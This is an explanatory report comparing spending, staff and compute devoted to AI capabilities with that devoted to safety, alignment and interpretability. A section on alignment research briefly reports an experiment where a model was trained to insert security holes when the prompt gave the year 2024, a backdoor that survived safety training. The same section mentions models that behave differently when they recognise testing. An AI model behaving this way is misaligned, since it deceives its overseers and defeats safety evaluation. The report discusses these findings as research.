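# Effort spent on AI capabilities compared with effort spent on alignment and interpretability, and whether more would bring results

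## What is being compared, and what would a gap show?

Companies that build artificial intelligence put most of their money, staff and computing power into making their systems more capable. Much less goes into alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the limits its developers intend, and into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials contributed, describes investment in AI capabilities as continuing to outpace safety efforts. Some people in the field think interpretability lags behind mainly because so few have worked on it. Others suspect that the problem would be hard to solve even with more effort. A gap in spending is consistent with both views, so measuring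 it cannot show on its own which is right.

### How a model comes to exist

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units called neurons. The connections between neurons have strengths, which are numbers called weights or parameters. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on. Before training, the output is useless. Training compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the patterns a network comes to rely on emerge from this process rather than being written in by programmers.

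Companies with frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, publish little about how they make them. The large models with full public records are somewhat less capable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents how six models were made, the largest with about 375 billion parameters. Pre-training came first and used most of the computing power. The model processed 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, predicting the next token at each point. Mid-training continued this on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work.

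The team then began post-training by making five separate versions of the model from the same weights. Each was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to success. One version specialised in search, and the others in knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. The team merged the five into a single set of weights, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations.

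The team can complete this whole sequence without learning what the weights ended up doing. The K2 Team released its code, training data, logs and dozens of intermediate snapshots, so anybody can read the full training procedure and every weight in the finished model, but they still won't know what the weights compute. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge sits in millions of weights. The code is short because it only describes a way of learning. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

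In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, whereas nobody wrote the steps by which a language model summarises a financial document. Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built.

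### What alignment and interpretability researchers do

Most alignment work today acts on a model's behaviour. Researchers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model towards the preferred kind. They also "red-team" the model, which means attacking it with hostile requests to find where its safeguards fail, and then train against the failures. Neither method requires understanding what happens inside the model.

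Good behaviour in a test has more than one possible cause. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who mentioned only 2023 would have seen a well-behaved model. Some recent models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which further weakens the evidence from tests.

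Interpretability researchers look for evidence inside the model. They record activations, the numbers that a model's internal units take on while it processes an input, and look for patterns that correspond to something a person can name. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, researchers must also test whether those patterns cause the model's output. For example, Amodei describes a chain that Anthropic's researchers traced in one model when it was asked, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An internal pattern for Dallas sets off a pattern for Texas, which together with "capital" sets off Austin. To test this, a researcher can suppress the Texas pattern and check whether the answer changes. If it does not, the proposed chain does not explain how the model reached its answer.

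"Safety research" is the wider term, covering alignment, interpretability, testing for dangers and related work. Its boundary is unclear because some work improves both safety and the product. The K2 Team, for example, trained a model to abstain, and a model that declines to answer when it should is both safer and more useful. The same is true of training on human preferences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also warns of "safetywashing", the use of safety as a motive for research that provides no net value for safety. The measured gap can therefore change a good deal depending on what is counted as safety research.

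### Four measures of effort

Money is the broadest measure, since salaries, chips and electricity all have a price, but accounting choices can change the figure a lot for the same work. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the full development cost of several models and attributed 29–49% of it to research staff if their pay includes company shares, and 19–33% if it doesn't.

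Counting people avoids the problem of valuing shares but has other problems. A headcount gives equal weight to a student with one graphics card and a company researcher with thousands of chips. It also leaves out the work done by AI systems, which developers already use to automate major parts of safety and oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

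Compute, short for computing power, can be measured in chips, chip-hours, money, or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The relevant figure for comparing research effort is research compute, which a company uses to develop models rather than to serve customers. Even so, a low share is hard to interpret. A field with 1% of the chips might have too few, or it might need fewer than a field that mainly trains enormous networks. Amodei points out that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computational resources.

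Outsiders can count published papers, but a count probably overstates safety's share of the effort, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret and fewer reasons to hide a safety result. It also gives a short note the same weight as three years of work by a large team.

These are all measures of what goes in. None of them shows how much anybody found out.

### Runs, programmes, fields and years

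It makes sense to compare the spending of one research field with that of another, or the cost of making one model with the cost of interpreting that model. A frequent mistake is to compare a whole field's budget with the cost of training one model. The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, follows many experiments, data generation and abandoned attempts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final run's share of research compute spending was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% for its competitor Z.ai. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but they suggest that counting the final run alone understates compute spending on capabilities by a factor of somewhere between four and ten, not counting salaries.

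Mixing up yearly and accumulated spending causes a similar confusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capabilities spending is 100 this year and has doubled every year, while safety spending has been 1 a year for ten years. This year's ratio is 100 to 1, but the accumulated totals are about 200 and 10, a ratio of 20 to 1. The yearly figure is a better guide to where effort is going now, while the accumulated figure better shows how much work a field has behind it, provided the old work still applies. Older interpretability work may not, because findings about a model's internals can go out of date when its developer retrains or replaces the model.

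### From a gap to a conclusion

The case for spending more on interpretability, in its boldest form, goes like this:

1. Interpretability gets a tiny share of the effort that goes into AI.
2. Its results would rise substantially if the effort rose.
3. Therefore, an effort comparable to the one behind capabilities would make models understandable.

Several writers come close to it. Quintin Pope offered an early version in a 2021 post, *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability methods, holds in *On optimism for interpretability* that frontier systems can be made understandable and that progress is tractable. Amodei urges other companies to put more resources into interpretability because each advance increases the ability to look inside models. But his position does not require equal effort on interpretability and capabilities.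 He bets strongly that, on its current trajectory, interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, though he worries that this is too slow.

The tiny share does not imply the conclusion without the premise about results. Perpetual motion machines attract almost no funding either, and nobody infers that funding would produce one. A small share might even be a bad sign, because researchers tend to drift away from problems on which effort yields little. Or it might only reflect the fact that customers pay for capability. One has to know how results respond to effort, and a simple formula makes the dependence visible:

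understanding = a × effort^b

The constant a sets how much understanding a given amount of effort produces. The exponent b, which economists call an elasticity, is roughly the percentage by which understanding rises when effort rises by one per cent. If effort grows by a factor of a thousand and b is 0.5, understanding grows by a factor of 1,000^0.5, or about 32. If b is 0.1, the factor is 1,000^0.1, or about 2. A tenfold improvement in understanding requires a hundred times the effort when b is 0.5 and ten billion times the effort when b is 0.1.

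A ceiling would be worse still. If current methods already deliver 90% of the understanding anyone could ever extract, no amount of effort can improve on the present by more than about 11%. The formula has no ceiling, so it stops being a good description close to a ceiling, where the effective value of b falls towards zero.

These values of b and the factor of a thousand are only illustrations, but research on other fields suggests what is plausible. A table of earlier studies in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85 for the response of new ideas to research effort, many of them based on patents or on whole national economies. For computer chess, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates returns to research of 0.825. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that fields made up of many disparate problems tend towards logarithmic returns, where each doubling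 of effort adds the same fixed amount, so a thousandfold increase gives about ten such steps. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour (b = 0.5) in young ones. The square-root result would be encouraging for interpretability, which is a young field, but the study compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that this is a good proxy for progress.

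Progress can continue despite diminishing returns. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry kept the doublings going by paying for the extra researchers.

Applying any of these numbers to interpretability is risky because the estimates depend on a good measure of output. *Estimating Idea Production* found a statistically significant effect of research input for chess, where the results of games between programs provide such a measure. For the productivity of a whole economy, the same kind of test could not rule out that measured research input had no effect. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility, and they count better evaluation among the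 field's most pressing needs. Without an agreed unit of understanding, b has no definite value. One researcher might count the concepts identified inside a model, another the share of its behaviour explained, and the two could get very different exponents from the same history.

Two further complications count against the bold conclusion. First, if researchers can explain only 1% of what a model does, then even 32 times as much is only 32%. Second, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the effort needed for interpretability could grow faster than the capabilities of models, until full understanding is out of reach. In the formula, this means that *a* falls. If *b* is 0.5 and each new generation of models halves *a*, effort has to quadruple every generation just to keep the same level of understanding.

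### What "understandable" could mean

The conclusion also hides an ambiguity, since people hope for at least three different things from interpretability.

The most modest result is a set of tools that catch some problems. In the experiment with the two years, a simple classifier that read the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the hidden trigger was active. This is useful, and it didn't require anything close to a full understanding of the model. But it didn't remove the behaviour, and catching one hidden habit doesn't show whether there are others. Even this benefit is in some dispute, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls it unclear how much practical value mechanistic methods add beyond simpler ones.

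Reliable assurance that a model is safe requires much more, because it is a claim that problems are absent. Engineers can put numerical bounds on how likely a jet engine or a nuclear reactor is to fail, but no current technique supports a comparably strong claim about the behaviour of a frontier model. Anthropic's stated goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, points in this direction, though detecting most problems could still leave serious ones undetected. More effort may improve detection gradually, since each new tool may catch something, but assurance might stay out of reach through years of steady progress and then arrive rather suddenly, once the methods cover enough of the model.

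Ambitious interpretability aims for a full or nearly full understanding of a model, meaning a causal account of how it computes its outputs. Pragmatic interpretability uses whatever internal evidence helps with a particular safety problem and does not try to explain the rest. A thousandfold increase in effort could plausibly transform the pragmatic programme without completing the ambitious one. The link from understanding to safety is also an assumption, which Barez and colleagues describe as common in the field and largely untested.

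## How much money and how many people go to safety and to capabilities?

Far fewer figures are available for spending on AI safety than for investment in AI. The companies that employ many of the safety researchers don't report how many they employ or what those researchers cost, so every total for safety depends partly on outsiders' guesses.

### Money going into AI

The most often quoted figure is for private investment, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts at $285.9 billion in the US in 2025. The US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year.

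Private investment is a loose measure of capabilities research. Much of it goes to companies that build products on other companies' models, and it excludes research that companies such as Google fund from their own revenue. Companies also don't spend the money in the year they raise it. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's reading of its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

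A company's own accounts are a better guide to what it spends. Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Its net loss for the year was much larger, at $42 billion, but roughly $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of financing that could turn into shares, not money the company spent.

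Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, rather than to serving customers. Doubling that gives nearly $12 billion a year. The estimate includes any compute Anthropic's safety researchers used, which it doesn't list separately.

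### Money for safety

Outside the companies, the money comes mainly from donors and governments. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250–600 million a year. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, put the field's annual funding at $150–400 million in January 2026. Both estimates are rough, and whether a grant to a policy institute counts depends on who is counting. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but that sum covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

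The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangers, has an annual budget of about £66 million. The newspaper Mint calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. Its US counterpart gets $10 million a year. Anthropic spends about that much on training, research and internal use in seven and a half hours. At $1.33 to the pound, the two institutes together have a little under $100 million a year. The British institute also received £240 million from the government in 2025, but this is not a yearly figure and would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year.

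Some money described as safety funding also pays for capabilities. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, had reportedly raised $8 billion by October 2026 (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). That is more than eleven years of the philanthropic and government money above, even at the top of the range. But the company says it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, so it would be wrong to count all of the $8 billion as safety funding, and probably wrong to count none of it. Outsiders can't see how much goes to each.

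Safe Superintelligence also had a reported valuation of $32 billion. A valuation is roughly the price of a share in the latest sale multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors think a company will be worth to them, not how much money the company has to spend.

### Why independent safety work in China has little money

Hardly any of this money reaches independent groups in China. According to ChinaTalk, independent AI safety there has "basically no money", which holds the field back more than any lack of concern about the risks. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China with a combined $2.2 trillion, and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable field.

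The obstacles are mostly legal. China's 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private donors to help pay for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but not to set their own agenda. Donors have responded accordingly, giving 37% of donations to health in 2023, 25% to education and around 10% to scientific research of every kind. Companies supplied 77% of the money, whereas in the US most of it comes from individuals. Chinese charities received only roughly $21 billion that year, compared with $557 billion in the US.

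Foreign donors can't easily make up the shortfall. A second law from 2016 requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public-security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that in the following years many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. A Western foundation that wanted to fund an interpretability group in Beijing would therefore need an arrangement the government accepts, and probably couldn't provide funding on a large scale.

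This leaves the Chinese state, which runs or backs the main institutions. None of them works primarily on safety. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier-safety research, but it also develops its own family of models. The Chinese counterpart to the Western safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people already employed by other institutions and has no budget or staff of its own.

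China's spending on AI safety sits inside larger budgets, where outsiders can't isolate it. Western totals miss this spending, so they are too low as estimates for the world. The lack of independent funding in China also means that a researcher with an unfashionable idea has few places to take it.

### What new wealth from share sales may change

Western safety philanthropy could grow quickly, because people who own shares in AI companies have promised to give away much of their wealth. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a record share sale of $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its seven co-founders say they will donate 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reports,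 into a public benefit fund. It matches employees' gifts of shares as well.

Nobody has said how much of this will go to AI safety. If the founders gave 1% of their pledge to it over ten years, that would be $112 million a year, between a fifth and a half of what Western philanthropists give to it now. If they gave 10%, that would be $1.12 billion a year, two to four times the present total. ChinaTalk predicts that the total will pass $1 billion within a year of the listings.

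Safety may receive less money than this, or receive it later. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The donors also have other causes. Several of Anthropic's founders and many of its staff have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that these links will shape the giving, but the movement also supports work on global poverty and animal welfare, and charities in both areas are preparing for the money. Some of the money that goes to AI safety may pay for politics rather than research. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects newly rich employees to want to influence American AI policy, and warns that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are in a position to use their money. Research groups might also have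 trouble using the money.

The sums are also unstable. In March 2026, when Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion, Transformer calculated that the same founders' pledges would be worth $37.8 billion, about a third of the later figure. On one Monday in November, the company's shares rose 15.9%. A rise of that size adds nearly $18 billion to a holding worth $112 billion, about thirty times the upper estimate for a year of Western safety philanthropy, and the holding could lose as much just as fast. A safety group that relies on these gifts depends on the commercial success of a company whose models it may need to criticise.

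### Counting people inside the companies

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March 2026 column by Olson (2026), estimates the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for signs that somebody did safety-related work. It identified 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

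Glass.ai defined safety broadly, counting security and the protection of users' mental health as well as alignment. It looked for people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties, where a company pays outsiders for finding flaws. But many people's public profiles don't reveal what they work on, so the search must have missed some.

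OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI. According to the full column in Mint, none of the three companies gave a number of its own.

The objection is plausible, since somebody who trains a model on human preferences might not call it safety work on LinkedIn. The companies could also have pointed out that the 11,000 employees include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, who don't do capabilities research either. If the true number of safety staff were three times as high as Glass.ai's, and only half of all employees did technical work, safety's share of the technical staff would be about 20%. Both assumptions are generous to the companies, and safety staff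 would still be a clear minority. But 20% is much higher than 3.4%, and the companies could settle the matter by publishing their staff numbers.

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and it was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. On Glass.ai's count, these moves would more than double the company's safety staff, though the second group is only about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees. Some of these people will work on keeping hackers away from model weights, which is valuable but doesn't help determine whether a model is aligned.

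### Counting people across the field

The most detailed public tally of the whole AI safety field, from September 2025, lists 68 active organisations with about 620 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, and 45 organisations with about 490 in policy, governance and advocacy. The total is about 1,100 full-time equivalents. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. A curve fitted to the technical headcounts since 2010 rises by 21% a year.

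The author found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each from its website. Several people in the field objected to the result. One of them, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the tally. The same critic pointed out that the tally omitted many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety outside organisations that use the word. The tally also includes some overcounting, because a few of the institutes on the policy list study AI ethics and society much more broadly, but overall it is probably too low. *Safety Research & Resources*, another machine-written page, cites a broader estimate of several thousand people from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

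The companies that appear in both counts show how much the definition of safety staff matters. The field tally gives 85 technical safety staff at three companies, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Six months later, Glass.ai found 373 at these three and xAI combined. Hiring can hardly explain a fourfold difference. Glass.ai tried to include anyone whose job touches on safety, while the field tally mostly included recognised research teams.

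### Interpretability alone

Interpretability is a small part of this small field. In the September 2025 tally, ten organisations have it as their main category:

| Organisation | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |

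They add up to 122 people, or about a fifth of the technical total. This is a rough count of interpretability researchers because each organisation gets only one category. Google DeepMind's 30 people, for example, all fall under miscellaneous safety research, including any who study the insides of models. The count also leaves out university groups that publish on interpretability but have no connection to the safety field.

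There is no good public total for interpretability spending, but the headcount allows a rough estimate. Assuming each of the 122 people costs between $300,000 a year (at a university) and $1 million (at a frontier company) in pay and overheads, the total is between $37 million and $122 million, not counting compute. The higher figure is about 1% of what Anthropic alone spends in a year on training, research and internal use. If the tally missed half the people in the field, the share would be about 2%.

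Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, ten times the higher estimate for the entire field. As with Safe Superintelligence, that figure reflects the price of the company's shares, not its research budget. At $1 million each, the 29 people in the tally would cost $29 million a year, or about 2% of the valuation. Some investors evidently expect interpretability to become a profitable business, which may bring in more money later.

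### One safety total, several ratios

People often reduce all of this to a single ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending. Published ratios run from 200 to 1, the low end of a range in Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, to 10,000 to 1. Much of such a spread can come from what people count as capabilities spending.

The safety total used here is $400 million a year, which falls within both ChinaTalk's range and Longterm Wiki's. Staff costs are assumed to be $1 million a year, including shares, for each of the 11,000 employees at the four companies. The other amounts come from the accounts and investment figures above, except the compute contracts, which Tom's Hardware added up from Anthropic's filing.

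| What the safety total is compared with | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Staff costs at four companies | $11 billion a year | 28 to 1 |
| Training, research and internal compute at Anthropic | $11.9 billion a year | 30 to 1 |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion a year | 715 to 1 |
| Anthropic's compute contracts up to 2036 | about $800 billion in total | 2,000 to 1 |
| The amount needed for the highest published ratio | $4 trillion a year | 10,000 to 1 |

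The safety effort is the same in every row. The first two ratios leave out most of the AI industry. The third includes a lot of money that has little to do with making frontier models more capable, and some that hasn't been spent yet.

The fourth ratio is wrong because it divides up to ten years of contracts by one year of safety funding. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, which would lower the ratio to about 260 to 1. The Korea Times may have made a similar mistake. It reports that Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on such obligations in the coming year alone, which is hard to reconcile with contracts that run into the 2030s and with the $131.7 billion the company had in the bank.

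The 10,000 to 1 ratio appears on Longterm Wiki beside its estimate of $150–400 million for safety. Together these imply that the world spends $1.5–4 trillion a year on capabilities, which is five to fourteen times US private investment in AI ($285.9 billion). The ratio has no traceable calculation behind it and shouldn't be used for safety as a whole. It would be closer for interpretability alone, since $285.9 billion divided by the low estimate of $37 million is about 7,700 to 1. But that calculation pairs a very broad figure for capabilities with the lowest estimate for interpretability.

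Another popular figure is 2,000 to 1, which the technology critic Tristan Harris credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Shortform's *#1079*, a summary of a podcast interview. It also comes without a calculation. Dividing US private investment by $150 million gives about 1,900, so the figure may come from a similar calculation, but that is a guess.

The ratios also depend on what counts as safety spending. The $400 million excludes the two government institutes, at nearly $100 million, and the companies' own safety staff. If Glass.ai's 373 people cost $1 million each, they would add $373 million. Including both groups would raise the total to about $870 million and cut every ratio in the table by more than half.

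A fairer comparison would set all of this against everything the frontier companies spend on developing models. Only Anthropic's compute figure is available here, so this estimate assumes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each spend the same amount. Four times $11.9 billion, plus $11 billion for staff, comes to about $58 billion, or 67 times the larger safety total. The true ratio could easily be twice or half that. Google and OpenAI may well spend more than Anthropic, which would raise it, but some of the staff in the $11 billion do no research, which lowers it. The evidence fits a ratio in the tens, or perhaps a few hundred, much better than one in the thousands.

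Even this comparison leaves out the compute that the companies' safety researchers use, though it counts their salaries. Compute made up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025.

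## What share of computing power do AI companies give to safety?

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier company that has published what share of its compute goes to safety. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. OpenAI pledged 20% in 2023, but it hasn't published enough to show how much of that its safety researchers received. At other companies, outsiders can sometimes estimate how much compute goes to research as a whole, but not how much of that goes to safety.

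### Where the compute goes

A frontier company uses most of its compute in four ways. It runs finished models for customers, which is known as inference, and it trains new models. It also runs experiments, most of them much smaller than a full training run, to find out which methods are worth using at full scale. The fourth use is safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or recording its activations.

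Safety research competes with other uses for the same compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chip time given to the interpretability team is therefore time that someone else in the company wanted, and managers can change the split whenever they like.

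The research group Epoch AI has separated research compute from inference at three companies:

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies' figures come from documents they had to publish before selling shares. Anthropic's figures are less certain. The $4.1 billion for training its models comes from a press report. Epoch AI worked out the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of the year's $4.5 billion in revenue. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative, but their total of $6.8 billion is reasonably close to the $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in Anthropic's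 later prospectus.

Research compute here covers final training runs, experiments and safety research. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs take only a minority of it. Safety's share will remain unknown unless a company measures and publishes it.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes that companies track and publish three things: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it considers compute among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The proposal came a few days after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the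 leading companies to coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

Anthropic measured how it used all its compute from 13 to 20 July, according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*. It counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation as safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). By this count, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety. Safety's share was about 12% for the part of the research that AI carried out.

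Anthropic calls these figures conservative. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capability work when the work advanced safety and capability equally. If such work took up a tenth of research compute, splitting it evenly would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%, but if it took up a hundredth, the share would rise by only half a percentage point.

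The company also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of how much it cares about safety. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model. A company could therefore report a low percentage whether it granted all of its safety researchers' requests or turned most of them down, and the warning doesn't help an outsider tell which.

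A single week is also a small sample. Safety's share would look smaller during a large training run than between runs, because the run raises the total computing power used. The share may well have changed since July, because Anthropic delayed a training run in November and began moving staff to safety work. Anthropic made this measurement itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like it.

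If Anthropic spends $11.9 billion a year on training, research and internal use of its models, 6% of that would still be about $710 million a year for safety compute. That is more than ChinaTalk's highest estimate for all Western philanthropy for AI safety. It is also six times the cost of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted at Anthropic, assuming $1 million a year each. Even if Glass.ai missed two-thirds of the safety staff, Anthropic would be spending about twice as much on compute for safety research as on the people who do it.

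The ratio of 67 to 1 between capabilities and safety spending at four frontier companies left out the compute that their safety researchers use. Adding $710 million for Anthropic's safety compute lowers the ratio to about 37 to 1. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also gave 6% of an equally large research budget to safety, it would be about 16 to 1. There is no evidence that they do, and they may well give less, since Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety.

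### What the 12% refers to

News reports disagree about what the second percentage means. Soni, Raj, Infobae and Globes all reported within about a day of the announcement that safety work received 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, which is very probably right. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, published more than five weeks later, says instead that AI-driven research used 12% of Anthropic's research compute.

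*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) loosely reports that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources go to "safety monitoring". The 6% and 12% are shares of two different kinds of research compute, not the low and high ends of an estimate for everything the company runs. The safety work includes alignment and interpretability research as well as monitoring.

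The two figures limit how much compute AI-driven research could have used. Safety received 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research and 6% of all research compute. AI-driven safety work can't have used more than that 6%, so AI-driven research as a whole can't have used more than about half of all research compute. If it used a quarter, its safety work used 3% of all research compute. The other 3% spent on safety came from the remaining three-quarters, where safety's share was therefore only 4%.

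It is less clear why safety gets a larger share of AI-driven research. One guess is that the biggest training runs, which use huge amounts of compute for capabilities, mostly don't count as AI-driven. If so, the 12% might be a better guide to how the company divides everyday research, and the 6% to how it divides its chips.

### From research compute to all compute

The 6% is a share of research compute, and the share of everything Anthropic runs must be lower, since a good part of its compute serves customers. Gan calculates from one frontier company's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. If all of that were research compute, and if 6% of research compute went to safety, then safety would receive

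0.73 × 0.06 ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4% of the total. Using Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, in which at least 66% of compute spending went to training, research and internal use, the result is 4.0%. With Epoch AI's 60% for 2025, it is 3.6%.

These estimates are illustrative because their inputs don't match. The 6% covers eight days in July, while the other figures come from accounts for much longer periods. Gan's 73% measures money, whereas Anthropic's snapshot measured compute in use, and some chips cost more than others for the same work. Not all compute that doesn't serve paying customers goes to research. Some could serve free users, sit idle or run the company's models for staff doing ordinary office work, which would make 4.4% too high. On the other hand, the 73% is a minimum, so the research share could be higher.

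Some safety compute isn't used for research. Companies run classifiers, programs that screen customers' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. Classifiers protect the public, but they add very little to anyone's understanding of how models work. They also use compute on every request, so the amount grows with the number of customers. A company could double its safety compute by screening more traffic, without running any more interpretability experiments.

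Total compute is also uncertain. Customers can use many models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it is debatable whether to count that compute as the model developer's or the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this choice can change the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%. The choice affects safety's share of total compute but not its share of research compute, which is one reason to prefer the share of research compute as a measure.

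### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

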